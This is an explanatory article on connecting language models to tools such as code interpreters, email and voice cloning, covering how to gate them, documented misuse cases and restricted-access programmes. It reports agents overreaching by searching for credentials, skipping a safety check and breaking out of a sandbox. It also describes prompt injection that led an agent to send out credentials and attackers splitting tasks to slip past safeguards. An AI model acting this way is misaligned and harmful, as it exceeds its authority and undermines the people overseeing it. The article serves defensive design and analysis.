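# Giving language models code execution, voice cloning and other tools: which capabilities to expose and how to gate them

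## What it means to give a language model a tool

A large language model is a program that takes in and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, look up today's share price or telephone anyone, and any harm it does comes through a person who reads the output and acts on it. Developers extend models by connecting them to tools, which are outside functions, such as a code interpreter or a speech synthesiser, that a model can call to get a result. An agent is a model combined with tools and run in a loop, in which it chooses tool calls, reads the results and continues until a task is done. The most familiar agents are coding assistants that edit files and run tests.

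An agent's errors take effect without human review unless someone adds a check. A gate is any check or limit between a model's request to use a tool and the effect of that use. Examples include permission rules, requests for a person's approval, and isolated environments for running code. A developer has to decide which tools to offer and how to gate them, and both decisions start from how a single tool call works.

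### The tool-call loop

Take a model with one tool, which sends email. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message along with a description of each tool. The description has a name (send_email), a note on when to use the tool, and the parameters it needs, in this case a recipient and a body.
2. The model answers with ordinary text or with a tool call. The call holds the tool's name and a value for each parameter, in a format that software can parse.
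3. The application reads the call and runs its own code, which hands the message to a mail server.
4. The application sends the outcome back to the model, typically as a string of text such as a confirmation or an error code.
5. The model writes its reply to the user or makes another call, and the cycle repeats.

After step 2, the model has produced only a short piece of structured text containing an address and a message, and no email has been sent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Most gates operate between steps 2 and 3, when the application can execute the request, refuse it, or hold it for a person to review.

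Software can return a refusal to the model the same way it returns a tool's result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one mode sends risky actions to a second model, which decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a blocked action returns to the agent as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a human. Because the agent can usually recover from a wrong refusal with one retry, the developer can make the gate stricter than if every refusal ended the task.

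Where a tool's code runs determines who can check a call before it executes. Developers run most tools themselves, but Anthropic runs some on its own servers, including web search and a code sandbox. Calls to those tools have usually finished by the time any trace of them reaches the developer's application. The developer can switch such a tool on or off, but checking individual calls is mostly up to the provider.

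Tool descriptions and format checks are weaker gates than they seem. A developer can write "never email anyone outside the company" into a tool's description, but the description is just more text for the model to read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that such measures shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it can do. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes every call match the declared format. This guarantees that the recipient field contains text, but not that the recipient is the right one.

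### Three tools of different kinds

A code interpreter takes a program as its input. With OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the model writes Python, runs it in an isolated virtual machine, and can keep rewriting code that fails until it works. The tool's description gives almost no idea of its possible effects, because those depend on what the environment allows. The same interpreter can average a column of figures or delete a folder. With a network connection and a mail password, it can also send email, so withholding a separate email tool from a model that has all of these restricts it very little.

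A speech synthesiser only turns text into audio in a chosen voice. OpenAI lets developers create a voice from a written description, and eligible customers can also create one from a recorded sample of up to 60 seconds. Its rules forbid impersonation. The risk depends on who hears the audio and who they think is speaking.

Voice clones fool listeners fairly easily. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 people. The listeners judged a clone and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group of 300, asked whether each clip was real or generated, recognised 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

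Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested a different cloning system with 1,290 listeners and got a lower figure. Listeners judged the clone to be the same person as the speaker it copied in 59% of responses. The recordings came from interviews and podcasts, and listeners matched two genuine recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, so the clone came within ten percentage points of a genuine recording. In most of these trials the listener could not name the speaker, and the speakers in the earlier study were members of the public recruited online, so neither result is much evidence of how a clone would fare with the speaker's own family.

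An email sender is narrow too. Its input is short enough for a person to check in seconds, so it is much easier to review than a program. But nobody can take back a sent message. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that revoking an agent's access does nothing about information a recipient already has. Any gate on an email tool therefore has to act before the message is sent.

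Developers now connect many tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), states that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. The protocol doesn't mandate a particular way of asking for approval, so each application has to build that gate itself.

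A language model can be given several tools at once. An office assistant, for example, could read its owner's mail, run Python on the attachments, send mail, and make phone calls in the owner's voice. Each of these tools exists, and at least one company is close to selling the strangest, phone calls in a cloned voice. Android Authority's *This T-Mobile MVNO is building a voice clone to take your calls* (2026) covers REALLY, a small American phone carrier with a test version of an agent that answers calls in the subscriber's voice, deals with the caller and sends a summary afterwards. According to PhoneArena's *This MVNO, powered by T-Mobile, clones your voice*, the agent also places calls and works with the customer's real number.

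### Authority, permission and approval

Suppose an assistant's owner tells it, "Send Alice a summary of the supplier contract." The assistant has a tool that can send any text to any address, but the owner has asked it to send one text to one person. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the availability of a tool, meaning what the agent can invoke, from authorisation, meaning what it is allowed to do.

Authority is broader than permission or approval. It covers everything an agent can reach and change with the access it has. For the office assistant, that includes the whole mailbox, every possible recipient, and anyone with a telephone. A permission is a rule that allows one specific operation or kind of access, such as reading the contracts folder. The owner gives a very broad permission by ticking "allow this app to send email" during installation. An approval is an explicit yes to one proposed action,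 from a person or a reviewing model. The owner gives one by clicking "send" after seeing the draft and the address.

Permission to read the contract does not include permission to pass it on, so an assistant that uploads the file to an outside summarising service has exceeded its permission, even if the summary is good and reaches Alice. Doing the same task with Python on the owner's machine requires no such disclosure, so how much authority a task requires depends partly on how the agent chooses to do it.

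Limits can also disappear between the owner's decision and the software that carries it out. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user's policy correctly records that a certain summary may go to Alice. The system then issues the agent a credential, and the credential says only that its holder may send mail. When the agent writes to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the message. Every component has worked properly and the policy has failed. They state the requirement as

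$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects those controls allow. The function $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's own terms. The condition requires every effect on the left-hand side to be in $[\![P]\!]$, the set of effects the policy allows. For the owner's request, the right-hand side contains one effect, sending the summary to Alice. With the generic credential, the left-hand side contains every message the assistant could send to anybody. Controls that are too strict still satisfy the condition, but they block some useful work.

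### Five sources of harm

An agent with more authority than its task needs is a risk only if something leads it to use the excess. Anthropic's account of Claude Code lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and Anthropic's account of containment adds a fifth, the user.

The first is a user who means harm. The agent does what this user asked, so the action passes any gate that compares it with the user's wishes, and asking the user for approval won't stop it.

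Overreach is an action taken to help with the user's task that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of overreach, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. In another, a deployment command failed its safety check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check. Overreach is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving. In a test, Claude Code's reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, which are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

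Honest mistakes, by contrast, happen when the agent has its facts wrong. It might mistake a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's branch of code for its own. The office assistant might email the wrong Alice.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to steer it away from its user's request. An assistant that opens email from strangers is constantly exposed to this risk.

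The last possibility is that the model is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, but that was several releases ago, when the reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the finding needs to be checked again for each new model. An observer may not be able to tell from a single action whether the agent overreached or had another aim. For example, Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish an assigned task.

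A gate often does not need to identify the cause, because blocking the action works regardless. But gates differ in what they can detect, and few suit all five cases.

| Source of harm | In the office assistant | Gates that can stop it | Gates that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who means harm | The owner loads a colleague's voice and has the assistant phone the payroll office | Consent checks on the voice; limits on who gets the tool | The user's own approval |
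| Overreach | The assistant lacks a password and searches old mail for one | Narrow permissions; approval of each sensitive step | Filters for injected text |
| Honest mistake | The summary goes to the wrong Alice | Approval by someone who knows which Alice; a short list of allowed recipients | A sandbox around the Python code, since the mail tool sits outside it |
| Prompt injection | A stranger's email contains an order to forward the inbox | Filters on incoming text; limits on recipients and network access | Vetting of the mail tool, which works as designed |
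| A goal of the model's own | The assistant copies files to an outside server for no purpose the owner gave it | Sandboxes; network limits | Any check that trusts the model's own explanation |

Requiring a person's approval seems to address much of this, but only when that person understands what they are approving. Anthropic asks developers to approve commands in Claude Code because most of them can read the commands. Its product for general office work instead puts a fixed boundary around the agent, since a typical user there cannot judge a line of shell code. The office assistant's owner can easily check an address but probably not a Python script.

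Limits on the environment have the widest reach because they hold whatever causes a harmful action. In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's routine-looking steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise tested only one prompt, so the rate is weak evidence about attacks in general, but the reason the attack worked applies more widely. The employee meant no harm and the model was following instructions from its own user, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

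Environment limits offer much less protection when a tool can cause harm through what it communicates. If the assistant is allowed to make phone calls and use the owner's voice, it can deceive the person who answers without exceeding its permissions. Restricting file access cannot prevent this, and restricting phone numbers prevents it only when the number is not on the approved list. The developer therefore has to check whose voice the assistant is using and what it is about to say.

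## How people misuse models that have tools

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to harm other people. In prompt injection and overreach, by contrast, the user is innocent.

The same tool call can result from misuse, prompt injection or overreach. Suppose an AI office assistant emails a company's payroll file to an outside address. This is misuse if the user asked for it in order to sell the file. It is prompt injection if the user only wanted a summary of the morning's mail, and a stranger's message contained a hidden instruction to forward the file. It is overreach if the user told the assistant to answer an accountant's question about one salary, and it attached the whole file to be helpful.

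In this section, the user is whoever gives the instructions, who may not be the account holder. Criminals steal API keys, the credentials that software uses to reach a provider's model, and run attacks through the key owner's account. One operation can also combine misuse with prompt injection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing sandbox. This prompt injection exposed the keys held in the sandbox, and the group then misused the models those keys unlocked to run further attacks.

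A user's intent is hard for a provider to judge. Some of the scientists in the same report used Claude to study toxins that have both medical and military uses. Anthropic banned them for connecting from countries it doesn't serve, and does not claim that they meant harm. Counts of banned accounts therefore measure rule violations, which include more than misuse.

### What tools add to a harmful request

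A model with tools can do much of the work that a text-only model leaves to a person, which saves that person a lot of time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one kind of intrusion in which the model worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next step.

An agent can also test and correct its own work. The 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had agents test its malicious programs against security products and rewrite any that the products recognised.

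Agents make it easy to repeat an attack. The group that stole the AI vendor's keys went on to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one method slightly for each.

Finally, tools can put the model in direct contact with victims. Anthropic (2025) reported a romance-scam bot that scammers used to generate their dating-app messages. By April 2026, a Chinese app studio had connected Claude to a network of more than 20 dating apps, where it talked to users directly while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

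Some evidence suggests that models change little for capable criminal gangs, which can already run programs, fix them and contact victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found offenders adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, wanted to be more efficient and make fewer errors. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely novel technique, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

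The objection is right about technique but much weaker about labour. One French-speaking activist in the 2026 report tracked 42 targets among European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and gained access to at least 14. The activist also built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data, so that anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. A state agency could have assigned a team to this work, but a lone activist without a model would probably have managed only a fraction of it.

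The overall size of the effect is unclear. Anthropic calls the extra harm that AI makes possible "uplift" and judges it case by case from an operation's speed, scale and depth, with no comparison group of similar criminals working without a model. It chose the cases in its 2026 report for being notable and novel, and says they are not typical. They are therefore weak evidence for the summary by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the report shows AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

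Agents working inside a victim's network were a small minority of the cyber misuse Anthropic caught, although they dominate the published cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 67.3% of them (about 560) used AI to write malware, while 6.5% (about 54) used it to help move through networks they had already breached.

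### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to carry out intrusions, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The operators built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of the model, which used ordinary open-source security tools through MCP. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

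Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of requests. At their peak, these involved several operations per second, too many for a person to have directed each one. People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided what data to take, and the percentage does not reflect these decisions. Since only Anthropic holds the full logs, outsiders have no good way to check the figure.

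The model's work was also unreliable. Its output included credentials that did not work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to verify everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle may be shrinking, since the group that attacked the AI companies in 2026 used a workflow that retested each finding before adding it to a report.

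Anthropic detected the campaign only because it went on long enough to trigger detection. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Cases from 2026

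The 2026 report describes several operations with at least as much automation, though it gives no percentage comparable to the 80 to 90%.

| Operation | Targets | Work done by the model | Work people kept | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Building and revising tools, running phishing, sorting stolen data | Targeting decisions; refining the automated workflows | Disrupted the activity, strengthened safeguards, shared intelligence |
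| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Many companies, including a software provider with about 200 affected customers | Nearly all the work in one 34-hour theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies | Setting general goals; extortion | Banned accounts; contacted victims, industry and governments |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Roughly 50 organisations | Scouting, searching for software flaws, unattended data collection | Development; some hands-on intrusions | Banned accounts; added monitoring |
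| Dating-app studio | At least 25,000 app users | Conversations as invented people | Live video calls and social media follows | Banned accounts; shared findings with other AI companies, Apple and Google |

The dating-app studio still needed people for work the model couldn't do. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid partly to appear on live video when a user wanted proof that the app was genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send.

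Companies find misuse through their own monitoring and through outside tips. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible, and investigators traced it to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic. OpenAI caught the ScopeCreep malware activity through its large-scale detection process for cyber abuse, despite the operator's precautions. It banned the ChatGPT accounts and worked with the code-hosting provider to take down the malicious repository.

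### Voice fraud in the official figures

Official statistics provide much less information about cloned voices than about impostor scams in general. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received over 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of more than $3.5 billion (FTC, *The Rising Scam Economy*, 2026). In these scams, the fraudster pretends to be someone else by text, email or telephone, which can be done without cloning a voice. Most of the reports involved no financial loss (Agostino, *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*, 2026). Business impersonators, who often posed as banks, accounted for $1 billion of the losses, and government impersonators for $920 million.

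The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints containing AI-related information in 2025, with losses of about $893 million (*2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). Investment scams made up 71% of those losses. They used AI mainly to generate conversations and fake endorsements. Some of the endorsements featured a celebrity's artificial voice, but the total doesn't separate these from the rest.

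A cloned voice would also help with business email compromise, in which someone posing as an executive or supplier asks for a payment. The FBI recorded about $3 billion in losses from this crime, of which $30 million were AI-related. The $30 million includes losses involving AI-written emails as well as cloned voices.

The narrowest figure covers what the FBI calls distress scams, in which the caller uses voice cloning to sound like a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. Their reports don't establish that a voice was cloned. A frightened person on a bad line may mistake either an ordinary impostor or a clone for a grandchild, and listeners are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones even in calm conditions.

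The true figures are higher than the reported ones by an unknown amount, because many victims don't report fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI also thinks that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Loss figures also leave out some of the harm. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently to get into a company's computer network, and a successful infiltration may never be recorded as a financial loss.

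The official data are therefore consistent with cloned voices playing a very small part in fraud, or a larger part that victims seldom recognise. They do not support attributing all, or even a large share, of the $3.5 billion to voice cloning.

### Experiments with automated scam calls

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested whether voice agents, some of them built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could carry out common phone scams. These included taking over a victim's bank account to transfer money, stealing email credentials, and persuading someone to hand over a gift card code. The agents had to hold the conversation and operate the relevant websites. They succeeded 36% of the time overall, with rates from 20 to 60% depending on the scam. The bank transfer took 26 actions, and the more complex scams took up to three minutes.

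For many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard username or password. The bank transfer also failed because the agent made mistakes on the bank's website. The 36% success rate therefore mostly measures whether an agent can complete the procedure, and is weak evidence of how often a stranger would believe the caller. Newer models should make fewer of these errors, so agents built today would probably succeed more often.

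Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, an automated caller that joins a language model to speech synthesis and telephone equipment. In its review of earlier work, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that the group's controlled experiments showed automated agents can extract sensitive information at substantial rates. Badhe's ScamAgent kept a memory of the conversation and broke a malicious goal into steps, which let it get past safeguards that examine individual prompts.

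An automated caller saves the criminal a worker's time on every call, and many copies can call at once. That makes some victims worth pursuing who weren't before. Anthropic makes the same point about cyberattacks, where the potential payoff stays about the same but cheaper labour makes previously marginal targets worthwhile.

### Which gate could have acted, and when

The framework used in the espionage campaign of 2025 paused before each attack until a person approved it, but that person was the attacker. Permission rules and sandboxes on the user's machine have the same weakness, because a malicious user can loosen them or turn them off.

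The provider can still act, because every request goes through its model. Refusals work best against careless users. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks in later sessions. With the dating apps, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few cases the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

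Monitoring that connects many requests can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. It eventually exposed the 2025 campaign, but only after the group had broken into several organisations. Attacks have since become very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ten-day investigation can protect later targets, but protecting the first would require detecting the attack within an hour or two.

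Bans come later still, and their effect is often temporary. The operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days and used other companies' models for the requests that Claude would refuse. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models and does not need Claude.

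This favours gates that act before a harmful request arrives, such as verifying customers and restricting the most dangerous capabilities to trusted users. Anthropic reached that conclusion for advanced biology, where it judged that a classifier could not tell good intentions from bad. But stolen keys weaken identity checks. One attacker used a victim's key for roughly three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Theft weakens capability restrictions less, because a stolen key gives access only to what its owner could use. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which is encouraging, although it can only count the misuse it detects.

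Victims control some of the most useful gates. The AI vendor had left production keys accessible from its testing sandbox. If it had kept them elsewhere, the attacker could not have used the planted instructions to steal anything.

A voice-cloning provider has its best chance to prevent misuse before the first call, when it can ask whether the speaker agreed to have their voice copied. Once a victim has sent money, only the bank can still stop the transfer. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 fraud incidents of all kinds, and the banks stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake.

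## Deciding what to expose, in what form and to whom

A developer can prevent the most misuse before anyone has the tool. At that stage, it has to decide whether to offer a capability at all, in what form, and to which customers. People often treat these three decisions as one and call it "release".

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, but Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has vetted, because that version will do more in cybersecurity and biology. Developers have to gate skills like these as well as tools, because the danger of a code interpreter depends on the model's skill in using it.

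Developers can also reduce risk by limiting the form in which they expose a capability. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting companies on its Enterprise plan use the earlier Mythos 5 to scan their own code for security flaws. The companies receive a list of findings with suggested patches, but they cannot prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output. Some risk remains, since a patch also reveals the flaw it repairs. But limiting access in this way let Anthropic serve far more customers than it would trust with the model itself.

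### What the decisions depend on

The first things to consider are how severe the worst plausible misuse would be and whether anyone could undo it, because these determine how many mistakes a developer can tolerate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Nobody can reverse an epidemic the way a bank can sometimes freeze a fraudulent transfer. Letting people download a model is also irreversible, because the developer can't recall the copies or shut them off as it could a service it hosts.

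The decision also depends on who bears the harm. Someone who lets an agent work on their own files has accepted a risk and can weigh it. But when a stranger clones someone's voice and uses it to make a phone call, neither the person whose voice was cloned nor the person who answers has agreed to any risk. The user's consent isn't enough in such cases, so the developer needs a form of the tool that protects those other people.

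The third consideration is how much the tool adds to what is freely available. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", whereas a text-to-speech tool with a stock voice gives a criminal almost nothing new. Such judgements go out of date quickly because they depend on what other developers release.

The case for restricting access has to be weighed against what legitimate users lose. Doctors testing OpenAI's voice-cloning model restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video made for a school project. Biologists lost a lot under Anthropic's broad block. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier responsible and cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology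 research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Developers hear about these losses because blocked users complain, but misuse that a block prevented usually leaves no trace, so the block's benefit is much harder to measure.

Finally, the developer has to ask whether it could detect misuse and stop it in time. In biology, it often can't tell misuse from legitimate research. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask for help with the same step. When requests look this similar, the developer has to rely on knowing who is asking. The developer can sell a capability to everyone if misuse shows up quickly in the logs and does limited damage, since it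 can then correct its mistakes as they appear.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the model starts from random noise and refines the sound step by step towards how the speaker would say the words. It needs no retraining for a new speaker, so the same model can produce a stock voice or a clone of a relative's voice, depending on the recording.

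This let OpenAI release the model well before it released cloning. ChatGPT began using Voice Engine for speech in September 2023, and in November developers could use it with six preset voices made from recordings by professional actors. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who had built a tool on the preset voices, was surprised to learn from OpenAI's account that each came from only 15 seconds of audio.

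OpenAI previewed its voice cloning on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), but declined to release it widely. A small group of partners had been testing it since late 2023. Edwards (2024), in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet*, reported that the company had planned a pilot programme that developers could sign up for, but scaled it back after more thought about the ethics. The partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They were not allowed to let individual users create their own voices in their products.

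OpenAI therefore withheld one form of a model that the public was already using. It said any broad release should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate. It also wanted changes outside its control: for banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, policymakers to explore protections for people's voices, the public to learn about deceptive audio, and the industry to get better at tracing where a recording came from.

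As of late 2026, OpenAI sells custom voices in two forms. Any developer using its API can create a voice from a written description, up to 100 per organisation. Only eligible customers, who apply through the sales team, can clone a voice from a recording, and each can create at most 20 this way. The speaker must also record a set consent statement, and the voice in it must match the one in the sample recording.

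The speaker check is the condition that has most clearly changed. OpenAI's guide to custom voices has rules against impersonation but doesn't mention a list of protected voices. It also doesn't make custom voices conditional on what banks do about voice logins. The experiments with cloned voices showed that listeners are still easy to fool. So OpenAI went ahead with one of its two safeguards visibly in place. It also kept the restriction on customers, which probably makes up for some of what is missing.

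A more cynical reading is that OpenAI's warning also served as advertising. Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* noted that OpenAI had made similarly dramatic statements about other products, including its video generator, Sora. But OpenAI also gave up sales to competitors during more than two years of restricted access, which would be an expensive way to advertise.

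### The argument that withholding achieves nothing

Those competitors were doing well. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, reported that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion in January 2024, about a year after launching a test version. Cases like this support a general argument against holding capabilities back:

1. Other developers already offer an equivalent capability, or soon will. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
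2. People who intend harm will use those alternatives.
3. Withholding the capability therefore prevents no harm.
4. Withholding it does cost legitimate users something.
5. The developer should therefore release it.

Some offenders do switch. The operator of the platform for virus researchers used other companies' models for the requests that Claude refused. Mark Lambert of the security firm ArmorCode told SecurityBrief, "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI." He said this while welcoming his firm's admission to Anthropic's programme for vetted customers, so he was objecting to restrictions on defenders, not to vetting.

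One reply is that the alternatives are seldom as easy to use. Having to download an open-weight voice model, find a computer that can run it and connect it to a telephone line will put off someone who is merely tempted, but not an organised gang, which can do this work once and then make thousands of calls. Coding agents can also do much of the setup, so it is probably getting easier.

Another reply is that when a large provider adds cloning to a product with millions of users, it reaches many people who would never have looked for it. An extra competitor also lowers the price for everyone, including criminals. But the other side can fairly answer that a hosted service can log requests and ban accounts, whereas nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer. If withholding drives offenders from hosted services to their own computers, investigators lose track of them.

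The best reply, I think it is fair to say on the evidence from cybersecurity, is delay.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available. Those fixes will still protect the software once attackers have such models. OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its code-scanning service as fixed. This gives some idea of how much can be repaired in a few months, though OpenAI didn't say how many of the findings an attacker could have used. Delay helps much less with voice cloning, because there is no equivalent fix that stops people from being fooled by a cloned voice.

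The argument from availability is therefore strong for voice cloning and organised fraud, where equivalent tools have been on sale for years, but weak for the most advanced cyber and biology capabilities while other developers lack them. It is also flawed for any technology, because even if withholding a capability prevented no harm, a developer could still sell it with gates and give legitimate users most of the benefit. And if every developer releases a capability because it expects the others to, their reasoning creates the availability they cite.

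### Restricted access

Under restricted access, a provider checks who a customer is and what work they do, relaxes its safeguards for them, monitors the account, and revokes access if they break the rules. OpenAI started its cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

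Both large cybersecurity programmes now have tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages for OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business check; multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days |
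| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems; writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work; background checks; outbound network controls |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity check; for individuals, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
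| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks on systems; writing exploits | Business and enterprise organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification |

Several of these rules protect against stolen access as well as dishonest applicants. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report used a victim's API key for roughly three weeks, and a key that expires after seven days would have cut that to one week at most. Caps on users limit how many people inside an approved company could misuse the access or have it stolen. If a company exceeds its cap, Anthropic suspends the programme in all of that company's workspaces until the company is back within the limit. Even after approval, an administrator at most organisations has to assign the access to particular people or projects, and OpenAI also has users turn on the reduced safeguards when they need them.

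The biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission and to name a person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to the company's specialised biology models, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier biology. Research customers have passed a further review and are monitored less strictly than Discovery customers, so OpenAI is partly substituting vetting for monitoring. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it launched Mythos 5.1.

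The published results mostly measure how useful access is. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. For this kind of work, almost all the benefit and risk depend on the decision to grant Red access.

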